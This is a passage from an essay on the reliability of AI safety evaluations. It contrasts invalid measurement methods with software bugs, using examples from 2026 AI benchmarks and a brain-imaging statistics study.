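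The limits of behavioural tests are a reason to develop interpretability tools, but they are not evidence that the existing tools work or can make up for those limits. An interpretability tool that nobody has tested would add little, and Barrett and colleagues also ask for evidence about the company's development process and organisation.

### Invalid methods and bugs

A reader could also accept the argument but object that bugs are the smaller part of the problem. Someone can fix a bug in an afternoon, but an invalid method can mislead a field for years even if its code is perfect.

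The way safety is measured can change the result greatly, even without a software bug. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave AI models the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The two formats needed different scoring, so the change reflects the whole method of measurement rather than how safe the models were.

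But bugs can have effects just as large. *HealthCraft* (2026), a test of AI models in simulated emergency medicine, had six bugs in its testing software when its developers circulated an early ranking. Three mainly hurt GPT-5.4, which followed the parameter names in the instructions literally, while Claude adapted to the error messages. The developers say the bugs at least partly produced the ranking. They fixed all six together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

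*Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) audited a public ranking of how safely AI models control robots, and found a bug that could penalise more capable models. The ranking was supposed to penalise unsafe actions, but the bug tied part of the penalty to success at the task. A developer who relied on the ranking might have chosen a less capable model because they thought it was safer.

The user often can't tell from the report whether the method or the code is at fault, but the same control can expose a fault in either. In brain imaging, for example, Anders Eklund and colleagues ran standard analyses on scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task, so any response to the supposed task had to be a false alarm. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, this showed that one method for judging the size of an active area was invalid at low thresholds,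 while a method based on peak activity worked properly. The researchers did not need to know in advance whether to look for a bad formula or a programming error.
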